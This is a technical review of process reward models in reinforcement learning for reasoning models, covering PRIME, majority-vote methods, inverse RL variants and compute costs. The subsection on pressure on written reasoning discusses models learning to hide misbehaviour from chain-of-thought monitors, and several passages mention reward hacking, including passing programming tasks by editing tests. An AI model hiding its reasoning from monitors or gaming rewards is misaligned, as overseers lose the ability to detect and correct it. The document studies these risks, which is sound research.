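PRIME's verifier is imperfect, but its answers come from outside the models. Several methods use no known answers, and they fail in ways the verifier prevents. TTRL, for example, has the policy write several responses to a problem and rewards those that agree with the majority.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, analyse this for a single problem with one correct answer, treating all wrong answers as one. Let $p$ be the policy's probability of answering correctly, and let $C$ of its $K$ responses be correct. In condensed form, the average change in $p$ under GRPO is

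$$\dot p = \eta\, p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\left[s\,\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $s$ is +1 if the method rewards the correct answer and −1 if it rewards the wrong one. The square root divided by $K$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and it is zero when all the responses agree.

With a majority vote, $s$ is +1 only when more than half of the responses are correct. For $K$ = 3 and $p$ = 0.4, the expectation is −0.07, so $p$ falls, which makes the majority wrong more often and pushes $p$ further towards zero. If $p$ starts above 0.5, it rises towards one, so the method reinforces whichever answer is already more likely.

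The same equation describes a verifier if $s$ doesn't depend on the policy. If the reference answer is correct, $s$ is always +1, the expectation at $p$ = 0.4 is +0.34, and $p$ rises from any starting point above zero. If the reference answer is wrong, $s$ is always −1, and training removes the correct answer. The damage is just as bad for that problem, but the number of wrong reference answers doesn't grow as the policy changes.

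In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, Yang and colleagues found that the majority vote became less accurate as training went on and that the policy's accuracy dropped sharply late in the run. Their method, Co-RL, trains two separate models and rewards each for agreeing with the other's majority answer. In their analysis, both models reach the correct answer whenever their starting probabilities of giving it add up to more than 1. A model that starts at 0.2 would fail by itself but succeeds with a partner that starts at 0.9.

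At the end of training, both models scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500 with Co-RL than with TTRL. Most of that gap reflects TTRL's late collapse. In the main comparison, which used Qwen2.5-7B, TTRL scored 74.4% and an enhanced version of Co-RL scored 76.4%, so the TTRL figure seems to come from before the collapse. Across 12 runs, the gain over TTRL was larger for pairs of models that agreed less often, with a correlation of 0.88. This is evidence that diversity matters when models label each other's work, but it doesn't show that PRIME needs more diversity.

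In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) take the labels from a teacher whose weights are a running average of the policy's past weights. The teacher's majority answer decides the reward, so a sudden change in the policy can't immediately change what earns a reward. They report stable training without collapse, but the final scores are mixed. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the teacher beat a plain majority vote on MATH-500 (80.8% against 79.8%) and AMC (53.5% against 49.1%) but lost on AIME (14.5% against 15.8%). When Yang and colleagues ran both methods on four other models, the teacher had the higher average on two and the lower on two. Averaging the weights of an implicit PRM in the same way could make PRIME's target change more gradually, but the PRM would be more outdated.

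Reinforcement learning on a learned step reward can collapse without answer labels. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with three different PRMs and no labels, and all three runs collapsed within 30 to 40 steps. Two fell from about 53% accuracy to 2.2% and 0%, and the third rose briefly to 55.2% before it also fell to 0%. The paper's own label-free method, which uses no reward model, rose from 53.0% to 64.4% and ended at 63.7%.

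PRIME uses the verifier both to train the PRM and to compute the policy's advantage. If the policy finds a kind of wrong response that the PRM overrates, the verifier labels those responses 0 in the next batch and the PRM lowers its scores. This breaks the loop in which a model is trained on its own judgments. But the verifier checks only finished responses, not how the PRM divides credit among the steps, which is the weakness IPVRM was meant to address. A team could test that division by sampling continuations from a few prefixes, as *Math-Shepherd* does, and comparing their success rates with the PRM's scores. This would be practical as an occasional check even if it takes too much compute to run on every batch.

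### Pressure on the written reasoning

An implicit PRM rewards every token of the reasoning, so it trains the policy directly on how its reasoning is written as well as on its final answer. Safety researchers monitor models partly by reading this reasoning, and they worry that a model could learn to write what scores well and leave out what a monitor needs to see. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, includes a guideline that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that graders accidentally scored the reasoning in some training of recent models, and it presented evidence that this had not damaged monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences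 of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with that analysis. Those graders were language models that read transcripts, and no one seems to have tested implicit PRMs for the same effect. The risk could be smaller with implicit PRMs because they learn only from final answers, which don't directly favour reasoning that looks well behaved, or larger because they reward every token and can pick up superficial features of the wording. Researchers could measure the effect by training the same policy with and without process rewards and comparing how often a monitor catches known misbehaviour from the reasoning alone.

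## What does online updating cost?

PRIME trains a second language model alongside the policy, so each iteration takes more computation and memory than training on outcome labels alone. Cui and colleagues claim "the same computational cost" as a traditional outcome reward model, which is close to true except that PRIME also needs a reference model. But the usual alternative to PRIME uses a verifier and no learned reward model, and a verifier takes very little compute to run.

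### Extra passes through the models

The extra work applies to every response that passes the prompt filter. The reference model runs one forward pass, which computes a probability for each token in the response. The PRM does the same, and a backward pass then computes how each of the PRM's weights should change. By default the PRM needs only one forward pass, because the probabilities used to score a response can also be used in the PRM's training loss.

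The backward pass takes most of the time in a PRM update. *KV-PRM* (2026) reports timings for an ordinary 3-billion-parameter PRM training on 8,192-token sequences on one A100 GPU. The forward pass took 29.8% of the time and the backward pass 70.2%, so a backward pass took about 2.4 times as long as a forward pass. The table applies that ratio to a 7B policy, with one unit equal to a single forward pass of a 7B model over the batch.

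| Setting | Extra passes | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME's default (starting model as reference) | Reference forward, PRM forward and backward | 4.4 |
| Current policy as reference | PRM forward and backward | 3.4 |
| Default, with rescoring after the PRM update | As the default, plus a second PRM forward | 5.4 |
| Default, with a 3B PRM and a 3B reference | As the default, in smaller models | 1.9 |
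| PPO's critic, without a PRM | Critic forward and backward | At least 3.4 |

In iStar, Liu and colleagues use the current policy as the reference, which saves a forward pass because the policy's token probabilities are already available. Rescoring adds about a quarter to the extra computation, and it did not improve the policy's training reward. Using a smaller PRM looks like the best way to reduce computation, since a 3B PRM trained a 7B policy almost as well as a 7B PRM did.

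Cui and colleagues argue that dropping PPO's critic can offset the overhead of the PRM. The table supports this when the comparison is with PPO, whose critic adds nearly as much overhead as the PRM. RLOO and GRPO have no critic to drop, so compared with them, all of the PRM's overhead is extra.

*KV-PRM* proposes a design for ordinary PRMs that needs less compute. A frozen model processes the response, and training needs a backward pass only through a few added tokens, which made training steps up to 2.9 times as fast. An implicit PRM can't use this design because its loss depends on the probability of every token in the response.

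### Memory

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. If a model has 7 billion parameters and stores its weights and gradients at 2 bytes per parameter, the weights and gradients take 14 GB each. AdamW, the optimiser Cui and colleagues use for the policy, also keeps two running averages for every weight. At 4 bytes each, the averages take another 56 GB in total. This brings the total to 84 GB, before counting the intermediate results that a backward pass needs.

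If the PRM trains in the same way, it adds another 84 GB, and a fixed reference model adds 14 GB for its weights. PRIME's default setting therefore raises training memory from 84 GB to 182 GB. Using the current policy as the reference removes only the 14 GB. The exact figures depend on the number format, but training the PRM always accounts for most of the extra memory.

A team can spread the models over more GPUs, which raises the hardware cost, or move each model to CPU memory while it is idle, which slows every iteration.

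### Refreshing a step-labelled PRM instead

Updating the PRM with step labels from sampled continuations instead would take far more compute. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a response with 10 steps and 8 continuations per step, which requires 80 continuations. At that rate, PRIME's batch of 1,024 rollouts would need 81,920 continuations.

Most continuations are shorter than a full response because they start partway through. If all ten steps are equally long, a continuation from step 1 is 90% as long as the full response and one from step 10 is empty. The average is 45%, so the 81,920 continuations contain as many tokens as about 36,900 full responses, or 36 times as many as the original batch.

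Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, cut each response at five evenly spaced points and sampled four continuations from each. By the same arithmetic, the 20 continuations average half the length of a full response, so they add ten responses' worth of tokens for each response the policy trains on. Continuations should therefore make up 91% of all generated tokens, which matches the share the paper measured.

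Singh and colleagues used the success rates of these continuations directly as step rewards, without training a PRM. They compared this method with GRPO on outcome labels, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and mathematics problems. After the same number of updates, accuracy was 1.5 points higher with step rewards. When both methods generated the same number of tokens, the step-reward method completed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for GRPO, and its accuracy was 14.3 points lower.

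Token counts overstate the extra GPU time that step rewards need, because a GPU can sample continuations in large batches much faster than it can train on them. The run with step rewards used up its token budget in 0.14 GPU-hours, compared with 0.43 for GRPO. Each update generated about 12 times as many tokens as a GRPO update but took only about 4 times as much GPU time. At equal training time, the run with step rewards was still 7.8 points behind GRPO. Sampling one continuation per cut instead of four reduced that gap to 2.2 points.

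Yuan and colleagues report that building a PRM from scratch with *Math-Shepherd* takes 38.8 times as many floating-point operations (FLOPs) as building an implicit PRM with the cross-entropy loss, counting both data collection and training. The gap is probably wider during reinforcement learning, because the implicit PRM's training data then takes no extra computation to collect, whereas *Math-Shepherd* would still have to sample every continuation.

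Refreshing a step-labelled PRM less often takes less compute. Labelling one batch every 100 training steps adds about 36% to the number of tokens generated over the run, and retraining the PRM takes further compute. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), training a PRM on existing step labels, either PRM800K or the *Math-Shepherd* data, took 32 to 48 GPU-hours on A100s. A refresh could use far fewer labels, but the PRM would still be up to 100 training steps out of date.

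### Timings from choosing among solutions

Yuan and colleagues also timed their 8-billion-parameter implicit PRM as it chose the best of several finished solutions (best-of-N sampling). The table gives the total GPU time as a percentage of the time spent generating the solutions.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Total with an ordinary PRM | Total with an implicit PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 200.9% | 301.6% |
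| Llama-3.1-8B | 171.1% | 241.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 111.1% | 122.2% |

The implicit PRM's scoring took twice as long as the ordinary PRM's in all three rows because it runs two models instead of one. (Another line in the published table lists the ordinary PRM's scoring time as 33.5% for Mistral-7B, which can't be right if the total is 200.9%.) With the 70B generator, scoring is a small part of the total, so the second model adds little time.

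We can learn little about PRIME's costs from these timings because they include no training. They leave out the PRM's backward pass and the policy's update, which makes up a large part of an ordinary reinforcement learning step. The 70B row is the least relevant, because PRIME's PRM normally starts as a copy of the policy and has the same size. The timings also depend on the software. Yuan and colleagues generated solutions with vLLM, a library built for fast generation, but scored them with a general-purpose library. That may be why scoring a solution with an 8B model took as long as writing it with a 7B model, even though scoring needs only one pass over the finished text.

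### A measured training step

Cui and colleagues publish no step times or memory figures for PRIME (2025), including in the README of its code repository. The code has been part of verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library, since March 2025, so other teams can time it. Wu, Liang and colleagues ran PRIME and GRPO in verl and published the time for each part of a step in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

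| Part of the step | GRPO, outcome labels only | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling responses | 195.7 s | 210.8 s |
| Reward model and advantages | 0.07 s | 475.1 s |
| Update | 76.4 s | 381.9 s |
| Whole step | 272.3 s | 1,068.0 s |

A PRIME step took 3.9 times as long as a GRPO step, which is much more than the number of passes implies. If the policy trains on each response once, its update takes one forward and one backward pass, or 3.4 units. PRIME's default adds 4.4 units, about 1.3 times the policy's update. In this experiment, that would add about 100 seconds, making a step 1.4 times as long as GRPO's, but the measured difference was almost 800 seconds.

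The update row is the strangest because PRIME's figure is five times GRPO's, even though both policy updates do the same calculation with different advantages. Memory is a plausible reason, as Wu, Liang and colleagues say that loading the additional model limits the batch size and slows training considerably. They may also have counted part of the PRM's work in that row. Their paper proposes a rival method that needs no PRM, so they had little reason to tune PRIME's implementation for speed. But a team that runs the available code without tuning it could see a similar slowdown.

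The ratio also depends on the share of step time spent updating the policy. That share was 28% in the GRPO run above. Singh and colleagues report 61% for their GRPO runs, which used a smaller model and short responses. By the same count of passes, adding PRIME to those runs would make each step about 1.8 times as long.

### When do fewer steps mean less compute?

Suppose outcome-only training needs $N$ steps to reach some level of reward, and PRIME needs $N/s$ steps that each cost $c$ times as much. The saving in compute is then

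$$\frac{N}{(N/s)\,c} = \frac{s}{c}$$

PRIME uses as much compute as outcome-only training when $c = s$. Cui and colleagues' 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency therefore reduces compute by a factor of $2.5/c$, where a factor below 1 means that PRIME uses more compute. The table also includes a 1.5-fold gain, the largest that the test scores support if RLOO's published average is wrong.

| Cost of a PRIME step, $c$ | Saving if $s$ = 2.5 | Saving if $s$ = 1.5 |
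|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (illustration) | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 (illustration) | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3.9 (measured by Wu, Liang and colleagues) | 0.64 | 0.38 |

An efficient implementation, with $c$ between about 1.4 and 1.8, would save compute if the 2.5-fold gain holds and would roughly break even if the gain is 1.5-fold. At the measured step times, PRIME uses more compute than the baseline in both cases. The last row combines two experiments, since the 2.5-fold gain came from a comparison with RLOO and the step times from one with GRPO. The two baselines should take almost the same time per step, because they differ only in how they turn the verifier's labels into advantages.

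Wu, Liang and colleagues also report that their own method reached equivalent accuracy with 29% of GRPO's GPU-hours and 15% of PRIME's. If the target accuracy was the same in both comparisons, PRIME needed about twice as many GPU-hours as GRPO. Because each PRIME step took 3.9 times as long, PRIME would have needed about half as many steps, a gain in sample efficiency between the two in the table. After 432 steps each, PRIME averaged 33.4% on seven benchmarks and GRPO 32.3%, but PRIME's run would have taken almost four times as long.

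By default, PRIME scores the responses before it updates the PRM, so the PRM and the policy can train at the same time on separate GPUs. Adding GPUs can therefore shorten a run, but the run uses just as many GPU-hours.

PRIME avoids the upfront work of training a reward model in a separate stage. The Qwen team used 618,000 in-house examples and a 72-billion-parameter reward model for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whereas PRIME used no extra examples and a 7-billion-parameter PRM. Skipping that stage saves nothing for a team that already has a verifier, because it wouldn't train a reward model anyway.

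Small gains can disappear once the time spent training an extra model is counted. Singh and colleagues tested a very light critic, a linear regression on the policy's internal states, refitted every iteration. Its better version finished 0.7 points ahead of GRPO at the same number of generated tokens. But fitting it added 23 to 24% to the training time, and at equal training time it was 0.7 points behind. They did not train PRIME's reward model, which takes far more compute but may also give more useful rewards. A similar test for PRIME would plot its accuracy and RLOO's against GPU-hours, with both running on tuned code.

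## What other methods keep step rewards current?

PRIME keeps its PRM current by training this second model on every batch, using only whether each answer was right. Among other methods, inverse reinforcement learning trains the PRM to score good example solutions higher than the policy's own failures. Off-policy correction reuses old labels but gives more weight to responses that the current policy would write. Another approach has no reward model and calculates credit for shared steps from the current group of rollouts.

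### Learning a reward from expert solutions

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain examples of expert behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy that earns it. Wu and colleagues' method, rePIRL, applies inverse reinforcement learning to reasoning. Their expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote four solutions to each of 7,000 maths and 7,000 programming problems from PRIME's training data.

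The PRM is a copy of the starting model with an extra output that scores each token, so it doesn't use PRIME's log-ratio. Wu and colleagues treat these scores as defining a probability for every possible solution $y$, proportional to $e^{r_\phi(y)}$, where $r_\phi(y)$ is the total score. They train the PRM to make the expert solutions as probable as possible, which gives the gradient

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{expert}}\left[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\phi}\left[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\right]$$

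where $p_\phi$ is the distribution that the PRM's scores define. The update raises the scores of expert solutions and lowers the scores of whatever the PRM currently favours. If the two kinds of solution are the same, the terms cancel and the PRM stops changing.

Sampling from $p_\phi$ is impractical, because it would require scoring every possible solution. Wu and colleagues sample from the policy instead and correct the difference with an importance weight:

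$$w(y) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(y)}}{\pi_\theta(y)}$$

Suppose there are only two possible solutions, A and B, and the PRM scores them equally, so $p_\phi$ gives each a probability of 0.5. The policy writes A 80% of the time. If ten samples contain eight copies of A and two of B, each copy of A gets a weight proportional to 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each copy of B gets 1/0.2 = 5. Both solutions then have a total weight of 10, which matches their equal probabilities under $p_\phi$.

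The policy's objective is the PRM's reward plus an entropy bonus:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(y)\right] + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)$$

With the bonus, the best policy writes each solution with a probability proportional to $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$, rather than always writing the highest-scoring one. If $\beta$ = 1, this distribution is $p_\phi$, and every importance weight is the same. In theory, the policy and the PRM therefore both move towards the expert's distribution.

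The algorithm that Wu and colleagues run departs from this theory. Each iteration has five steps.

1. The policy writes four responses to each problem, and the expert solutions to the same problems join the batch.
2. The verifier labels every response, and the policy's correct responses count as expert solutions from then on.
3. Each wrong response gets an importance weight.
4. The PRM trains to lower the weighted average score of the wrong responses and raise the average score of the expert set.
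5. The updated PRM scores the policy's responses, and RLOO trains the policy on the verifier's label plus 0.05 or 0.1 times the PRM's reward.

In step 4, a response's score is its average score per token, not the total. Wu and colleagues chose the average to reduce reward hacking. With a total, if expert solutions and failures differed in length, the PRM could separate them just by adding a small constant to every token's score.

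The importance weights still use totals, which is a problem for long responses. If two wrong responses have the same score but log-probabilities of −100 and −120, the less likely one gets $e^{20}$ times the weight, or almost 500 million times. The PRM would then learn from only one or two failures in each mini-batch, usually long ones. Wu and colleagues compute the weights from logarithms, which prevents numerical overflow but doesn't even out the weights. They report that weighting works better than updating the policy more often between PRM updates. An experiment with equal weights for all the wrong responses would test the weighting more directly.

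They counted correct responses as expert solutions to address instability they saw in preliminary runs. This raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's average on five maths benchmarks from 31.7%, the same as plain RLOO, to 33.5%. So this model's whole gain in maths over RLOO depended on the verifier sorting the responses, though most of the difference comes from two AIME problems.

### Does PRIME need stronger assumptions?

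Wu and colleagues argue that PRIME is a simplified rePIRL with extra assumptions. In their analysis, PRIME's log-ratio can serve as both the outcome reward and the step reward only under two conditions. The outcome reward must be the total reward of the whole response, and each token's reward must equal the change in value that the token causes:

$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}) = r(s_t, a_t)$$

In PRIME, both conditions hold by definition because the running sum of token rewards serves as $V$. As with any implicit PRM, though, that sum may not match the policy's real chance of success.

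Their practical objection is stronger. The verifier checks only whether the answer is correct, so PRIME can only distribute that one signal across the tokens. It can't learn to prefer clear steps to muddled ones unless clear steps also lead to more correct answers. This matters if the aim is readable reasoning, but much less on benchmarks that score only the final answer. A PRM trained on Claude's solutions can also learn to reward Claude's phrasing.

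They also describe PRIME's loss as rePIRL's loss without the importance weights, and say it compares samples from the reference model with samples from the policy. But PRIME never samples from the reference model. It trains the PRM on the policy's correct and wrong responses, which is close to what rePIRL's algorithm does after the verifier has sorted them. The remaining differences are Claude's solutions, the importance weights and the form of the score.

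One of these differences favours PRIME, whose PRM updates shrink as the prediction approaches the label. In rePIRL's derivation, the same solutions can appear in both terms, so the balance between the terms would stop the scores from growing. But once the verifier sorts the responses into two groups, no solution appears in both, and the PRM can keep lowering its loss by moving the groups' scores further apart. A very low learning rate and gradient clipping slow this down, and the small weight on the PRM's reward limits the harm.

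rePIRL uses the same verifier as PRIME but also needs expert solutions. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude with the open model DeepSeek-R1 as the expert, they got comparable results, so the expert doesn't have to be proprietary.

### How rePIRL compares with PRIME

Wu and colleagues trained two small models with each method, making two passes over the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks and two programming benchmarks. For maths, it gives both the accuracy of one answer per problem, generated by always taking the likeliest token, and the average accuracy over 16 sampled answers. TANGO, from Zha and colleagues, trains a language model alongside the policy to write judgements of the steps.

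| Method | Qwen2.5-3B maths, one answer | Maths, 16 answers | Programming | Qwen3-4B maths, one answer | Maths, 16 answers | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4% | 24.2% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 24.9% | 34.0% |
| RLOO, labels only | 31.7% | 30.1% | 24.1% | 38.4% | 37.3% | 35.5% |
| TANGO | 30.2% | – | 25.6% | 37.8% | – | 34.3% |
| PRIME | 29.9% | 29.1% | 25.2% | 39.3% | 37.5% | 31.1% |
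| rePIRL | 33.5% | 30.8% | 27.7% | 41.6% | 38.5% | 39.8% |

In maths, rePIRL beats PRIME by 3.6 and 2.3 points with one answer per problem. With 16 answers, which is the less noisy measure, it leads PRIME by 1.7 and 1.0 points and RLOO by only 0.7 and 1.2 points. (Wu and colleagues report a one-answer lead over RLOO of 2.8 points on the smaller model, but the difference in their own results is 1.8.) The programming results favour rePIRL more, but they use only one answer per problem.

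PRIME did worse than RLOO on maths with the 3B model and on programming with the 4B model. A rival team ran PRIME, and with only 7,000 problems per subject, PRIME's PRM, which starts with rewards of zero, had little time to learn. Still, this is another case in which PRIME's process rewards did not reliably help a small model.

Only rePIRL and the imitation baselines had access to Claude's solutions, so part of rePIRL's lead may come from this extra information. But fine-tuning the 3B model directly on the same solutions lowered its maths average from 28.4% to 20.6%, and RLOO afterwards raised it only to 25.7%. For a small model, learning a reward from a stronger model's solutions seems to work better than imitating them.

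PRM size mattered more than it did in PRIME's experiments. Halving the 3B policy's PRM to 1.5 billion parameters lowered the policy's maths average from 33.5% to 31.8%, and pairing the 4B policy with a 1.7B PRM lowered its average from 41.6% to 38.7%. Both results are within 0.3 points of RLOO's, so the smaller PRMs saved compute but lost almost all of the gain over RLOO.

Wu and colleagues also froze a finished PRM and used it, with no verifier, as the reward for training a new copy of Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH problems, the new policy did about as well as one trained on verified answers. They added a format penalty to prevent reward hacking, as *ScalePRM* did with its format rules. A PRM trained alongside a policy learns from responses at every stage of that policy's improvement, which may make it a better fixed PRM than one trained on a single model's output.

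In their timings, training the 3B model on maths took 9 hours with RLOO, 13.3 with rePIRL and 14.6 with PRIME. PRIME therefore took 1.6 times as long as RLOO, which is close to the ratio expected from counting passes through the models. By comparison, Wu, Liang and colleagues measured a factor of 3.9 for PRIME against GRPO.

### Telling good solutions from the policy's own

rePIRL's loss is mathematically equivalent to training a discriminator, a model that learns to tell expert solutions from the policy's. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, train such a discriminator directly and apply it to each step. Their reference solutions come mainly from the policy itself. A verifier checks its responses, and the correct ones go into a buffer, which the method periodically prunes and refills with newly found solutions.

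For a step $c$ that follows the text $s$, the discriminator's estimate that the step came from a reference solution is

$$D_\phi(c\mid s) = \frac{e^{f_\phi(s,c)}}{e^{f_\phi(s,c)} + \pi_\theta(c\mid s)}$$

where $f_\phi$ is a learned score. The step's reward is $\log\left(D_\phi/(1-D_\phi)\right)$, which simplifies to

$$r_\phi(c\mid s) = f_\phi(s,c) - \log \pi_\theta(c\mid s)$$

This resembles PRIME's log-ratio with the current policy as the reference model. But $f_\phi$ is an ordinary score that doesn't have to come from probabilities that add up to 1, so the ceiling on an implicit PRM's scores doesn't apply.

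The reward has a simple meaning if the discriminator is perfect and the buffer contains only the current policy's correct solutions. In that case $e^{f_\phi}$ is the probability of the step among correct solutions, and Bayes' rule gives

$$r_\phi(c\mid s) = \log\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid s,c)}{P(\text{correct}\mid s)}$$

A step's reward is the logarithm of the factor by which it changes the chance of success. If the wrong multiplication in the ticket problem cuts that chance from 0.75 to 0.125, the reward is log(1/6), or −1.79. A step that leaves the chance unchanged gets zero. Jin and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it explains how labels on whole responses can yield sensible step rewards.

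In practice, the buffer also contains solutions from earlier versions of the policy. The discriminator can then learn to tell old writing from new and reward the policy for writing as it used to. The PRM can therefore be up to date while its reference solutions are stale, so how often the buffer is refreshed matters as much as how often the discriminator trains.

The policy trains on a weighted mixture of this reward and GRPO on the verifier's labels. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and using 160,000 questions, Jin and colleagues raised the average on eight maths, science and programming benchmarks from 48.9% to 57.5%. The released PRIME model, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, averaged 48.2% on the same benchmarks. This is weak evidence for comparing the two training methods, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already scored higher than the PRIME model before AIRL-S training. On MATH-500, the two finished models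 scored 80.2% and 79.2%, a difference of five problems. The main comparison also doesn't include a run trained on outcome labels alone from the same starting model, so it doesn't show what the discriminator added.

Other adversarial methods use examples from different sources. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses written expert reasoning and any policy response that reaches the expert's answer as positive examples. The negative examples are responses with other answers and corrupted copies of the expert's reasoning. These copies differ from the original only where errors were introduced, so they give the discriminator a form of step-level supervision without annotators.

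Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, remove the verifier too. Their judge learns to tell reference answers from the policy's answers, and its estimate is the policy's only reward. It scores only finished answers, not the reasoning, so it provides no step rewards, but its training shows what keeping a judge current involves. If the judge becomes too accurate, the method skips some of the judge's updates so that the policy still gets a useful signal. For their last experiment, they also mixed the policy's past answers into the judge's training data and averaged the judge's weights over time.

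On four-digit multiplication, training with judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters matched training on exact rewards. On a programming task that the policy could also pass by editing the tests, training with a 32-billion-parameter judge did better than training on exact rewards, but only after 4,000 steps, and the exact-reward runs were shorter than that. Larger judges gave better results, which supports Wu and colleagues' finding about PRM size.

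### Reweighting old labels

All of these methods need new judgements of the policy's latest responses, or at least new samples. Ackermann and colleagues try to correct a reward model using only the labels collected before training. They test this on summaries and chat replies, where each label is a preference between two whole responses and new human labels would be expensive.

A small example shows why more data from the starting policy can't repair the reward model. Suppose summaries get better as they grow to 40 words and worse after that, and a simple reward model can only learn that longer is better or that shorter is better. Most of the starting policy's summaries have 20 to 40 words, so the model learns that longer is better. Once the policy writes summaries of 40 to 60 words, shorter is better, but collecting more 20-to-40-word summaries will never show this.

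Ackermann and colleagues call such an estimate statistically inconsistent. Their argument depends on the reward model being too simple to fit the true reward everywhere. A model that could learn the full curve would be right for both policies, given enough data across the whole range. Large language models are flexible, so this error may be smaller for them than the error from having too few labels.

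If the old data contains a few summaries of 50 words, the reward model can learn more from them by counting them more heavily. For a labelled pair of responses $a$ and $b$, the correct weight is

$$w(a,b) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(b)}$$

With these weights, the average loss on the old pairs equals the expected loss on new pairs, but the estimate can have high variance. If training makes each token of two 100-token summaries 5% less likely, the pair's weight is $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,000. A few pairs would then dominate the training data. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

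They therefore cap the ratio at 10 and raise each weight to the power of 0.001, which makes the weights nearly equal. The pair with a weight of 1/28,000 then gets 0.99, and no pair can get more than 1.0023. The retrained reward model learns from almost the same data as the original, so the correction is far weaker in the experiments than in the theory.

The full method trains the policy on 100,000 samples, retrains the reward model with the weights, and repeats. At each stage, it moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy and resets PPO's critic. The table gives the share of responses that beat a reference response, as judged by the same reward model that labelled the training data.

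| Policy and task | Standard reinforcement learning | With correction, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 ± 2.7% | 73.6 ± 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, and they remained when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the reward model as labeller and judge (57.0% against 70.4%). But most of the improvement seems to come from the KL penalty. In an ablation on Pythia 1B, standard PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The retrained reward model and the critic reset therefore added only about four points, based on a single run per method. In another test, using stronger weights by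 flattening them less gave win rates of 70.0% to 74.3%, compared with 74.4% for the default.

A second reward model may also help by making different mistakes from the first, so that the policy can't keep exploiting the same ones. Training two reward models with equal weights and different random seeds would test this.

Retraining less often worked better. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the critic is inaccurate for a while after each reset. PRIME has no critic, so the finding probably doesn't count against its schedule of updating on every batch. The correction raised total training time from 549 to 653 minutes.

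No one seems to have tried this correction on a PRM. It would add little where a verifier supplies free labels for new responses. It could be more useful for human step labels, such as those in PRM800K, which are too expensive to collect again. However, mathematical solutions are often longer than summaries, so the weights would need even more flattening.

### Credit from the current rollouts

When several responses to a prompt begin with the same words, GRPO doesn't give every token in a response quite the same credit, although it appears to. Sullivan and Koller (2025) prove this in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* by regrouping the terms of GRPO's loss.

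Suppose the policy writes four solutions to the ticket problem, with labels 1, 1, 0 and 0, so GRPO's advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The first three solutions open with the same sentence, and the fourth does not. Because the text is identical, changing the weights affects that sentence's probability in the same way in all three, so its total credit is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1.

The same number comes from treating the sentence as a step with its own success rate. Two of the three solutions that contain it succeeded, against half of the group. In general, for a set $\lambda$ of responses that share a stretch of text, the total credit is

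$$\sum_{i\in\lambda} A^i = |\lambda|\cdot\frac{\operatorname{mean}_\lambda(r) - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where $|\lambda|$ is the number of responses in the set. In the example, this is 3 × (2/3 − 1/2)/(1/2) = 1. The success rate of the responses in $\lambda$ is an estimate from sampled continuations, like *Math-Shepherd*'s soft labels, except that the policy has already written the continuations. Because GRPO recalculates the rate for every group, it can't go out of date.

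The proof assumes a version of GRPO that weights all tokens equally and takes one gradient step per batch. The proof only regroups the loss, so it adds no information that GRPO wasn't already using. RLOO has the same hidden structure, because its advantage is the response's reward minus the group mean, multiplied by $K/(K-1)$. The labels-only baselines in PRIME's experiments and PRIME's outcome term therefore already assigned some credit to shared openings.

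How much this matters depends on how much text the responses share. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths and found some shared text in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses, though two responses starting with the same word were enough to count. The share of tokens in common openings rose sharply only as the policy's accuracy levelled off, which is also when its responses become less varied.

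The credit is also limited to exact matches. If one solution says "so" where another says "hence", every later token gets only its own response's label, even if the mathematics is identical, so a mistake in the middle of a long solution will rarely fall inside shared text. A rate based on two or three responses is also very noisy. A PRM can do better in both cases because it generalises from similar steps in other responses.

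### The frequency problem and λ-GRPO

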